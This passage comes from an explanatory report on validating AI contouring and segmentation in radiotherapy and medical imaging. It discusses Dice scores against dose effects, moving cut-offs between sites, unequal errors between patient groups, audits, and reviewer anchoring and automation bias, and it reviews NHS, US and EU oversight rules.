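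Reference masks can also contain the same mistakes as the model they are used to test. Many large datasets start from a model's outlines, which people then correct. When Hémon and colleagues compared several models on one such dataset, the TotalSegmentator model had a Dice score above 0.99 for 9.7% of the structures, compared with 0.5% for a competitor and none for their own model. People rarely match that closely, and in the liver cancer study mentioned earlier, even one reader's repeated outlines agreed at only about 0.95.

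Hémon and colleagues suspect that some of the reference masks were TotalSegmentator's own outlines, though they cannot prove it. A model tested against its own output gets a nearly perfect score, whether or not the outline is right. The researchers recommend that experts audit a sample of the references, and that future tests report results separately for original human outlines, outlines supplied by a model and outlines corrected by a person.

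### Small misses next to a radiation target

The Dice score gives every voxel the same weight, but some voxels matter far more than others. In radiotherapy, the dose falls steeply at the edge of the target. If an outline leaves out a sliver of a healthy organ there, the planning software can greatly underestimate the organ's highest dose.

*A combined automatic organ at risk contouring and synthetic Computed Tomography solution* compares automatic and manual outlines for radiotherapy of the pelvis. The bowel bag, the region that contains the loops of bowel, had an average volume of 2,959 mL and an average Dice score of 0.91. One dose limit applies to the 0.5 mL that receives the most radiation, which is less than 0.02% of the volume. The dose to this part differed by more than 2 gray on average between the automatic and manual outlines. The difference depended strongly on how far down each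 outline went. If an otherwise perfect outline missed 30 mL at the lower end, its Dice score would still be 0.995.

A large error far from the target may hardly matter, so a low Dice score is not a reliable warning either. *Salivary glands auto-segmentation in head and neck radiotherapy*, a review, describes a study of 20 patients in which measures of overlap and distance had little or no correlation with differences in dose for most organs. Another review, *Next-Generation Segmentation in Radiotherapy* (2026), reports that in HaN-Seg, a competition for outlining organs in the head and neck, more accurate outlines did not clearly lead to better compliance with dose limits.

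The relationship also varies by organ. *AI-Based Dose Compliance of Secondary Organs at Risk* found smaller differences in dose when outlines of the oral cavity were further apart. But *A novel approach to radioembolization treatment planning*, which covers a treatment that delivers radioactive beads to liver tumours, found larger differences in dose when Dice scores were lower. Many of the outlines in that study matched poorly, with Dice scores below 0.50 for 29% of patients. The Dice score may therefore be better at revealing gross errors than at ruling out small, harmful ones.

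*Cross‐anatomical evaluation of a deep‐learning auto‐contouring system* indicates how often such errors affect a decision. Across 29 organs, the doses and volumes from automatic outlines were within 5% of those from manual outlines for 88.1% of structures. Of the dose-limit violations, 73.7% appeared with both outlines, 24.6% only with the automatic one and 1.7% only with the manual one. If the manual outlines are right, the 24.6% are false alarms, which may lead planners to change a good plan. The 1.7% are more dangerous because the automatic outline would have hidden them. These hidden violations occurred for about one in a thousand of the limits checked.

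This kind of comparison can make automatic outlines look safer than they are. *Analyzing the Relationship between Dose and Geometric Agreement Metrics for Auto-Contouring*, for example, applies the dose from the patient's existing plan to both outlines. If planners had worked from the automatic outline, they would have steered radiation away from the outlined area, and the part of the organ left outside it could have received a higher dose. In a stricter test, researchers make a new plan from the automatic outline and calculate the dose to the organ as a human reader outlined it.

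Many developers do not test the dose. *From Vision to Context* (2026) reviews 13 studies of models that outline radiotherapy targets using prompts such as text. All 13 report Dice scores, but none reports the effect on dose.

A hospital can set a tighter tolerance near the target, since earlier work suggests that an organ's distance from the target is a good guide to how much its outline may vary. It could also calculate the dose separately for each model's mask. Suppose an organ has a limit of 45 gray and the five masks give maximum doses of 40, 41, 41, 42 and 47. Because one dose exceeds the limit, a person should review the case even if the masks agree at 0.97. Comparing doses would not reveal the error if all five masks left out the same sliver of the organ.

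### Moving a cut-off to another hospital or scanner

A threshold that works on one set of scans may fail on another. Adhikary, Chabi and Mastmeyer (2026) tested this in *Bound-Aware Per-Organ Recall Risk Control for Multi-Organ CT Segmentation*, with a model that gives each voxel a probability of belonging to each of 12 organs. A voxel counts as part of an organ if its probability reaches that organ's threshold. Using 236 scans from the AMOS dataset, they set the thresholds so that the masks would miss no more than 10% of each organ on average, with 90% confidence.

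The guarantee held in tests on other AMOS scans. The researchers then applied the same thresholds to 163 scans from another dataset, RAOS, which includes many patients who had had organs partly or completely removed. The average share missed was above 10% for seven of the 12 organs. These are some of the results:

| Organ | Threshold | Missed on AMOS | Missed on RAOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liver | 0.892 | 6.3% | 8.5% |
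| Right kidney | 0.741 | 6.4% | 14.3% |
| Pancreas | 0.107 | 6.3% | 15.2% |
| Duodenum | 0.024 | 6.3% | 29.7% |
| Adrenal glands | 0.000 | 0% | 0% |

The adrenal glands stayed within the target only because their threshold was zero, which marks the whole scan as adrenal gland. This misses no adrenal tissue, but the result is useless. Only the liver, stomach and bladder stayed within the target with a meaningful threshold.

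Counting the organs that pass can be misleading. When the researchers set the thresholds with only 59 AMOS scans, the number of organs that failed on RAOS typically fell from seven to two. The smaller sample required a larger safety margin, which lowered the thresholds. As a result, the masks missed less of each organ but included more surrounding tissue.

Surgery was probably not the main cause of the failures. The average share missed was 11.1% in patients with no organ removed, 11.1% after partial removal and 12.2% after complete removal. Sex and the use of contrast agent also made little difference. The dataset lacked details about the scanners, so the researchers could not identify the cause. A hospital may not be able to predict which differences matter, so it should test a cut-off on its own scans even if its patients seem similar.

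With 25 RAOS scans, the researchers could reset the thresholds for six organs: the liver, spleen, stomach, bladder and both kidneys. They required at least half of the marked voxels to be correct on average. The pancreas needed about 40 scans and the oesophagus about 80, while the duodenum, gallbladder and adrenal glands did not meet this standard even with 100. The researchers suggest manual review for organs whose thresholds could not be reset with 25 scans. All the local scans came from one site, so other hospitals might need more.

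Conformal risk control, described earlier, needed only 10 to 15 scans for the same six organs, but its guarantee is weaker. With 25 scans, it kept the average miss rate below 10%, but the rate exceeded 10% in up to 17.4% of cases, depending on the organ. With the stricter method, this happened in at most 1.0% of cases. Paul and colleagues likewise needed local images to bring their average miss rates back below the target.

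Changing the scanner can also affect the number of reviews. In *Does Image Disagreement Help Decide Which Breast Ultrasound Predictions to Defer?*, Nazarov, Gharib and colleagues (2026) had a model classify breast lesions as benign or malignant in 811 patients with two ultrasound images each. The researchers left out one scanner at a time, used data from the others to choose a cut-off that would send 10% of patients to review, and applied it to the scanner they had left out. There, it sent only 4.1% to 7.5% of patients to review. All the scanners belonged to one institution, and moving to another hospital could cause a larger change.

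A signal that ranks patients better can still let through more errors when its cut-off was set on other data. On one scanner, adding disagreement between the two images to the model's confidence slightly improved the ranking. But with the cut-off from the other scanners, the combined signal accepted nine more patients and three more errors than confidence alone.

### Unequal errors between patient groups

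Jones and colleagues showed that withholding uncertain cases can affect some groups more than others, as Nazarov and colleagues note. This can happen when a model has seen few examples from a group and makes confident mistakes on it. Suppose a hospital has 900 scans from group A and 100 from group B:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Bad outlines before flagging | 45 of 900 (5%) | 15 of 100 (15%) |
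| Scans flagged | 100, of which 36 are bad | 10, of which 3 are bad |
| Bad outlines among accepted scans | 9 of 800 (1.1%) | 12 of 90 (13.3%) |

Flagging lowers the overall error rate among accepted outlines from 6% to 2.4%. But an accepted outline is now 12 times as likely to be bad in group B as in group A, up from three times before flagging. The software flags about the same share of each group, so comparing review rates would not reveal this disparity.

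In the breast ultrasound study, a test that did not leave out any scanner found that the cut-off accepted 94.1% of the benign cases and 83.4% of the malignant ones. Sending a larger share of the cancers to a person seems desirable, but the model had still called 46 of the 221 accepted cancers (21%) benign. A hospital that tracked only the overall acceptance rate of 90.6% would not see the missed cancers or the difference between diagnoses.

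Setting a separate threshold for each group can help, as it did for organs. In the study by Adhikary and colleagues, a single threshold for all 12 organs missed the target for five or six of them, even on AMOS scans, because it was too strict for easy organs and too lax for difficult ones. But setting a threshold for a small group takes a lot of data. By the earlier calculation, a hospital needs 59 accepted scans with no bad outlines to show that the error rate is below 5%. If a group makes up 5% of accepted scans, the hospital has to collect about 1,180 accepted scans to get 59 from that group. Until then, it could review every scan from the group.

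A test can also miss a problem if it includes too few people from a group. Giebeler and colleagues used 18 chest scans, all from white patients, so their results cannot show whether the models do worse for patients of other races. The Mayo Clinic researchers plan to compare flagging rates between groups, but they would also need to compare the errors that flagging misses, as the example of groups A and B shows.

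### Auditing the outlines that nobody flagged

To find errors among accepted outlines, a hospital has to check some of them. Each week, software can pick a random sample of accepted scans for a reader to outline without seeing the model's outline. Suppose a software update causes the model to miss the tumour completely in 20% of accepted scans. If five scans are checked each week, the chance of finding at least one such failure is 1 − 0.8⁵ = 67% in the first week and 89% within two weeks. Rarer errors take much longer to find.

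The hospital also needs to know how many audited outlines would fall below the limit if nothing were wrong. If the quality limit is the 10th percentile of reader agreement, about 10% of one reader's outlines would fall below it when compared with another reader's. If 10 of 100 audited AI outlines fell below the limit, the AI would be doing no worse than a human reader, but 20 would be a clear warning. A second reader should check the outlines that fail, in case the first reader made the mistake.

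A random sample may include few small tumours or few patients from a new site, so the hospital can audit more of these and correct for it when estimating the overall error rate. Suppose it accepts 200 outlines, 20 of small tumours and 180 of large ones. It audits ten from each group and finds four bad outlines, all of small tumours. The estimated error rate is 40% for small tumours and zero for large ones, which gives (20 × 0.4 + 180 × 0) / 200 = 4% overall. Without the correction, the estimate would be 4 / 20 = 20%.

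The hospital should report the results separately by site, tumour size and patient group, with the number of audits in each. Splitting by all three at once would leave too few audits in each combination. For example, three sites, three sizes and four patient groups make 36 combinations, so 200 audits would give an average of fewer than six per combination. Some groups will also look worse by chance when many are compared, so the hospital should confirm a suspicious result with more audits before changing the cut-off.

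Measuring the flag rate requires no extra outlines, so the hospital can track it every week. In the earlier example of 59 kidney scans a week, the hospital would expect nine flags at the usual rate, with a standard deviation of 2.8. Eighteen or more flags in a week would be a reason to investigate, so a jump to 24 would be noticed in the first week.

A fall in the flag rate is easier to overlook because staff have less to review. If the rate dropped to 5%, the hospital would see about three flags a week, which could be chance. Over four weeks, it would see about 12 instead of 38, far below the normal range. The models might have improved or started making the same errors, and staff can find out which with an audit.

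Each check leaves some errors undetected:

| Check | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Readers outline a random sample of accepted scans | Errors that all the models share | Rare errors, and errors that the readers share |
| Results by site, size and patient group | Poor results that an average hides | Problems in small groups, or in groups the hospital does not record |
| Weekly flag rate | A sudden change in the scans, patients or software | Errors that leave agreement unchanged |
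| Rules about volume and number of organs | Empty masks and extra organs | Wrong outlines that look plausible |
| Comparison with removed tissue or later scans | Errors that the readers share | Errors in patients without surgery or follow-up |
| Dose calculated from the model's and a reader's outlines | Small misses that affect treatment | Errors in the reader's own outline |

If one of these checks raises an alarm, the safest response is to review every outline from the affected scanner, site or patient group until the hospital finds the cause. The hospital can then use newly outlined local scans to reset the cut-off, and test it on other local scans before accepting outlines without review again.

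## What happens when a person reviews the flagged cases

A flag reduces harm only if the reviewer corrects the outline. The earlier cost example assumed that reviewers correct 80% of bad outlines. The actual share depends on the reviewer, the time available and what the screen shows. Recent studies suggest that reviewers often leave much of an error in place.

### Revising outlines of the pancreas

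In *Benchmarking robustness of automated CT pancreas segmentation* (2025), Oviedo, Lopez–Ramirez and colleagues from Microsoft and Johns Hopkins University followed the whole process, from setting a limit based on disagreement between human readers to revising an outline. They collected 903 CT scans of people with no known pancreatic disease, used 803 to develop their models and kept 100 for testing. Four people independently outlined the pancreas on each test scan.

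The researchers set a lenient limit, the worst human performance, and measured the share of the model's outlines that exceeded it. Their best model had an average Dice score of 0.88, compared with 0.89 for the human readers, and a surface Dice score of 0.77, compared with 0.75. But in most comparisons, a smaller share of model outlines than of human outlines exceeded the limit, because the model had a small group of poor results that could not be seen in the averages.

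Software then flagged the outlines with high uncertainty, and people revised them, which raised the share above the limit to 0.99. The revisions took an average of 1.54 minutes per case, which the researchers describe as a 23-fold reduction in workload. That implies about 35 minutes per case without the model. If the average covers all 100 test scans, the work took less than 3 hours instead of 59.

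The flags must have found nearly all the poor outlines, because any that nobody revised would have stayed below the limit. The result is weaker evidence of accuracy, because a revised outline is partly a human outline and will usually fall within the human range even if it misses the true edge.

The human range also came only from healthy test cases, and Oviedo and colleagues call the resulting reliability estimate an upper bound. A tumour or inflammation can blur the edge of the pancreas, so readers would probably disagree more, the model would fail more often and revisions would take longer. A hospital that treats pancreatic cancer would need a new reader study on diseased pancreases before relying on the 0.99 or the 1.54 minutes.

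### Anchoring and automation bias

Anchoring means giving too much weight to the first information one sees. Automation bias means relying too heavily on a machine's answer and discounting evidence against it. This bias can lead a reviewer to accept a wrong result or overlook a problem that the software did not point out.

Guberina, Khouya and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI-based contouring algorithms influence physicians in the online adaptive radiotherapy*, measured how much of an error remains after a physician corrects it. In online adaptive radiotherapy for bladder cancer, software transfers the outline of the target from an earlier scan to a new one, and a physician corrects it before treatment. Thirteen physicians corrected outlines from several algorithms without knowing which algorithm had produced each one. The researchers then looked at 13 sections where two algorithms had differed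 by more than 5 mm, and used nearby landmarks, such as bone, to determine where the outline should have been.

In 151 of 169 comparisons (89%), the outline that started worse was still worse after correction. On average, about 70% of the original error remained, so an outline that was 10 mm off would still be about 7 mm off. The best physician left 43% of the error, while another removed none of it on average. Physicians with more than two years of contouring experience did only moderately better than those with less.

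The physicians noticed the errors, since they changed the worse outline more in 119 of the 169 comparisons. But they didn't change it enough, and the final outline still depended on which algorithm had supplied the first one. Unclear images may be part of the reason, because someone who cannot see the edge has little basis for moving the outline.

More reviewers would not have solved the problem. When Guberina and colleagues merged the physicians' corrected outlines into a consensus, about 62% of the error remained. With a 3 mm safety margin around the target, 38% of the sections would have received too little radiation before correction and 23% after it. The study covers one hospital and a small number of deliberately chosen sections, so the figures could differ elsewhere.

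Anchoring also affects estimates. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. The AI improved performance overall, but in about 7% of assessments its wrong advice led experts to change a correct estimate to a wrong one. The AI's number had nearly as much influence on the final answer as the expert's own first estimate. An expert who first estimated 40% and then saw 60% would end up close to 50%.

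A compromise between the expert's reading and the AI's is sensible when the AI is about as accurate as the expert. It makes less sense when the AI's result has been flagged, because there is already reason to doubt it.

Wrong AI advice can make readers much less accurate. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers gave correct ratings 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Few real products would be wrong this often, so the experiment shows how strong the effect can be, not how many errors it causes in practice.

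In a trial with a more accurate AI, the benefits far outweighed this harm. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports 5,264 diagnoses that pathologists made with AI help. In 477 of them, the pathologist had been wrong without the AI and was right with it. The AI was wrong in 120 cases, and the pathologists gave the same wrong answer in 93. They had also been wrong without the AI in 81 of those 93, and they gave up a correct diagnosis in the other 12.

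Those 12 are only 0.2% of all the diagnoses, but the rate is higher among the AI's errors. Of those 120 cases, the pathologists can have been right without help in at most 39: the 12 in which they gave up a correct diagnosis and the 27 in which they did not follow the AI. They therefore adopted the AI's error in at least 31% of the cases where they had been right without help. This second rate is more relevant to a queue of flagged scans, which contains far more errors than ordinary work.

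However, readers in these experiments received no warning that a particular result was doubtful. A flag gives that warning, which might reduce the bias. *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes a mammography tool that alerts radiologists when they should rely on their own judgement instead of the AI. Radiologists found 95% of cancers with this tool (the article also gives 93%), compared with 73.3% with a standard AI and 61.7% without AI. The false-alarm rates did not differ significantly. Manisha Bahl, one of the researchers, says larger studies are needed.

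### Agreement between readers who start from the same mask

When two readers correct the same mask, their outlines are usually more alike than if each had started from scratch. *Reducing inter-observer variability and interaction time of MR liver volumetry* (Chlebus, Meine and colleagues, 2019) reports this result in 21 patients. Three readers outlined each liver by hand, and two others corrected a model's mask. The average difference between readers' liver volume errors was 2.75% with manual outlining and 0.69% with correction, and the average time fell from 10 minutes to 2.

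The smaller difference could mean that the outlines were better, or that both readers had kept the same errors. The results for individual patients include examples of both. The table gives the error in each reader's volume compared with a careful reference outline.

| | Three readers, by hand | Two readers, correcting the mask |
|---|---|---|
| Patient 10 | 22.6%, 22.9%, 22.2% | 1.6%, 0.1% |
| Patient 12 | 3.1%, 0.2%, 2.4% | 7.7%, 7.7% |
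| Patient 15 | 11.4%, 5.2%, 6.5% | 0.5%, 0.4% |
| Average of all 21 | 5.8%, 3.6%, 4.7% | 3.5%, 3.1% |

In patient 10, all three readers who worked by hand left out a large lesion. The model's mask was 11.5% off, and both reviewers corrected about three-quarters of its slices. In patient 12, the two reviewers agreed perfectly on a volume that was further from the reference than any of the hand-drawn ones.

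Disagreement fell by three-quarters, but accuracy hardly changed for most patients. The average error fell from 4.7% for the hand-drawn outlines to 3.3% for the corrected ones, and most of that improvement came from patient 10. Without that patient, the averages are 3.8% and 3.5%. In 11 of the 21 patients, the corrected outlines had a larger average error than the hand-drawn ones.

The comparison has other weaknesses. Different people worked in the two groups, and one of the two reviewers had helped to draw the reference outlines. Chlebus and colleagues also compared only the sizes of the readers' errors, ignoring their direction. If one reader's volume was 3% too large and another's was 3% too small, the difference counted as zero.

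Arjmandi, Sebzari and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical validation of AI‐assisted contouring in prostate radiation therapy treatment planning*, avoided the first problem by having the same two oncologists work both ways, two months apart. Three experts then agreed on reference outlines. These are the average Dice scores:

| | Prostate | Rectum | Bladder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oncologists against each other, by hand | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.91 |
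| Oncologists against each other, correcting AI | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| First oncologist against the reference, by hand | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| First oncologist against the reference, correcting AI | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Second oncologist against the reference, by hand | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| Second oncologist against the reference, correcting AI | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.94 |

The AI made the oncologists more consistent and slightly more accurate when outlining the bladder, which has a clear edge. For the prostate, they agreed more with each other but less with the reference. The AI's prostate outlines had scored only 0.74, and the oncologists' corrections brought them closer to the reference, but not as close as the outlines the oncologists drew themselves.

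Arjmandi and colleagues point out that this may not be a bias, since the oncologists may have consciously decided that the outlines were good enough and that further changes would not affect treatment. This is plausible, because the differences in radiation dose mostly disappeared when planners made a new plan for each set of outlines. But the increase in agreement would be misleading under either explanation.

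Few researchers have checked for automation bias. Darby, Kilgour and colleagues (2026), in *Inter-observer variability in radiotherapy contouring with the use of autocontouring software*, reviewed 25 studies in which readers corrected automatic outlines. Nearly all found higher agreement between readers, but only the study by Arjmandi and colleagues explicitly assessed it for automation bias.

### If the smaller difference becomes the next limit

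If a hospital replaced a 2.75% limit for liver volume with the new figure of 0.69%, the tolerance for a 1,500 mL liver would shrink from 41 mL to 10 mL. Readers who work by hand typically differ by more than 10 mL, so many of their outlines would now count as bad. In patient 12, the hand-drawn volume was within 0.2% of the reference but differed from both reviewers' volumes by more than 7%, so it would fail against either one.

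If the hospital tested the model against corrected versions of the model's own masks, as in the TotalSegmentator example, the model would also seem more accurate than it is. A more accurate model could score worse on the same test.

The effect can also build up. If developers retrain the model on corrected masks, its next outlines will look more like what reviewers accept. Reviewers will then make fewer changes and agree more, and the limit will become stricter again, although nobody has shown that the outlines are closer to the true edge.

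A shared source of errors can also exaggerate the benefit of AI help. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, 2026), 51 high-school students looked for arthritis in 50 knee X-rays with and without a deliberately imperfect AI. Their accuracy rose from 60.4% to 65.3% with the AI when judged by labels from the same public collection as the AI's training labels. A radiologist and two trainees then graded the images again and considered 23 of them too ambiguous to call. Judged by the panel's grades on the other 27, accuracy rose only from 78.4% to 80.8%, which could be chance. The panel members often disagreed with each other, so their grades are not a perfect standard either, but the apparent benefit depended on which labels were used to measure it.

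A hospital can avoid these problems by setting limits and testing models only with outlines that readers drew without seeing a mask. It therefore needs to record which of its stored masks were drawn this way.

### What to show the reviewer

The simplest protection against anchoring is to hide the mask until the reviewer has drawn an outline. *Who Goes First* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) reports an early experiment on this idea. Nineteen veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in X-rays of 40 dogs. Some saw the AI's answers immediately, and the others had to give their own first.

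Readers who answered before seeing the AI's answer agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong, and did not take longer. They rarely changed their answers after seeing the AI's, so they also missed some good advice. They were less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. Ignoring the AI does less harm on flagged scans, where its answer is more often wrong.

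Drawing an outline from scratch takes longer than correcting one. Suppose correcting takes 2 minutes and fixes 30% of bad outlines, while redrawing takes 10 minutes and fixes 90%. If a bad outline does as much harm as losing 60 minutes of staff time, as in the earlier example, the extra 8 minutes are worthwhile when the chance of a bad outline is above 8 / (0.6 × 60), or 22%. In that example, 44% of the scans flagged by the looser cut-off had bad outlines, so redrawing them is worth the extra time.

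After the reviewer finishes, software can compare the new outline with the model's. If the two agree as closely as two readers' outlines would, the reviewer's outline can be kept. If not, the reviewer should look at both and consult a colleague if the difference could affect treatment.

Another option is to show the mask and highlight the regions that are probably wrong. This saves searching, but the highlights can be wrong too. In *MISeg-Agent*, An, Xu and colleagues (2026) built a tool that highlights suspicious slices and suggests points where a second model should add or remove tissue. When the researchers applied every suggestion automatically to 120 CT cases, the average Dice score fell from 0.927 to 0.701. When software screened the suggestions first, the score still fell, to 0.892. The tool therefore shows a preview and leaves the decision to the user. Highlights can also draw attention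 away from the rest of the scan, so the reviewer should check the whole organ before seeing them.

Extra information on the screen does not always help reviewers catch errors. Court, Douglas and colleagues (2026), in *Can physics review catch prescription and PTV margin errors*, gave five medical physicists 20 automatically generated radiotherapy plans, five of which contained planted errors. Two physicists missed every wrong safety margin. The other three found them all, but also flagged most of the correct margins they checked. Labelling the outlines as having a standard or non-standard margin made no difference, nor did adding a reference outline. The team suggests preventing such errors earlier, with default values and an alert when someone changes them, and using software to check the margins.

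### Managing the queue

If the queue contains only flagged scans, reviewers may start to expect an error in each one and change outlines that were fine. Mixing in some unflagged scans, without saying which they are, makes these unnecessary changes easier to detect. These scans can also serve as the random audit described earlier, if the reviewer outlines them without seeing the model's mask.

To measure the share of bad outlines that reviewers correct, the hospital can also add old scans with known errors, as Court and colleagues did, as long as it keeps them out of patients' records. If reviewers correct 14 of 20, the estimate is 70%, although with so few scans the true share could be anywhere from 46% to 88%. If the share is low, a stricter cut-off would mostly add work, and the hospital should improve the reviews first.

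Another warning sign is that reviewers change less and less over time. Doolan's *Detecting Automation Bias* compared automatic outlines with the final versions from four radiotherapy staff. For the brain, three of them corrected less than staff had when the hospital first tested the software. One person made much larger changes in the ten days after Doolan presented the findings, as the average surface Dice between their final outlines and the automatic ones fell from 0.95 to 0.66.

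Staff can also have good reasons for making fewer corrections. *Auditing the clinical usage of deep-learning based organ-at-risk auto-segmentation in radiotherapy* covers 1,255 patients over 18 months, during which the share of organ outlines that staff left unchanged rose from 21.5% to 40%. The audit links changes in editing to software updates, changes in local practice and fewer edits that made no clinical difference. Only a comparison with independent outlines can show whether staff have come to trust the AI too much.

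Limiting the length of the queue also helps. In the study by Rosbach and colleagues, time pressure did not make experts adopt wrong advice more often, but their errors were larger when they did. If a careful review takes 5 minutes, a reader with an hour can review 12 scans. If software flags 20, the reader should carefully review the 12 with the lowest agreement instead of spending 3 minutes on each. The other eight need to wait or go to another reader, because accepting them by default would defeat the purpose of flagging them.

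### What official rules require

In NHS radiotherapy, healthcare professionals must review AI-generated contours whether or not they are flagged. NICE, which issues guidance on treatments and technologies for the NHS, allows the health service to use nine AI contouring tools while researchers collect more evidence. Its *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies to aid contouring for radiotherapy treatment planning* (2023) states that the tools "must be used with healthcare professional review of contours". NICE's *Information for the public* states more explicitly that a professional "will always review the contours".

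In *Clinical evaluation of the efficacy of limbus artificial intelligence software*, planners made 20 prostate treatment plans from uncorrected AI outlines of healthy organs. In five of the plans, they gave up some coverage of the target to protect organs that the AI had outlined wrongly.

AI can still save time when a person reviews every outline. NICE estimates savings of 3,750 hours (3 minutes per plan) to 52,500 hours (42 minutes per plan) across 75,000 treatment plans, according to the Society of Radiographers' *AI can be used to speed up radiotherapy treatment planning*.

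The Royal College of Radiologists, in its *Guidance on auto-contouring in radiotherapy* (2024), asks hospitals to set aside time in staff job plans for reviewing and editing contours. It also expects them to test the software on local data before use and to keep monitoring it afterwards.

In the United States, clinicians must review and approve the outlines drawn by the AI systems that Guberina and colleagues describe, and both a physician and a medical physicist must approve each new treatment plan. These systems reached the market through 510(k) clearance, which is based on similarity to an earlier device and does not in itself show that a tool agrees with readers as closely as they agree with each other. A hospital can check the device's public 510(k) summary to see whether the manufacturer used reader agreement as an acceptance criterion, who the readers were, and whether they started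 from an AI mask.

*What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) explains that the EU's AI Act classes diagnostic AI as high-risk and requires human oversight for its use. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias and override the output, but it does not require a person to check every result. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates for the high-risk duties as 2 December 2027 and, for AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices, 2 August 2028.

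Staff can therefore skip unflagged outlines only where no such rule applies, for example in a research project that measures thousands of scans. In radiotherapy, they can use the flags to decide how thoroughly to review each outline. A reader could redraw the flagged outlines without seeing the mask and correct the others in the usual way. However, staff may start to treat unflagged outlines as already approved and only glance at them. One way to reduce this risk is to reveal whether an outline was flagged only after the reader has checked it once, and then send the flagged ones to a colleague to redraw.
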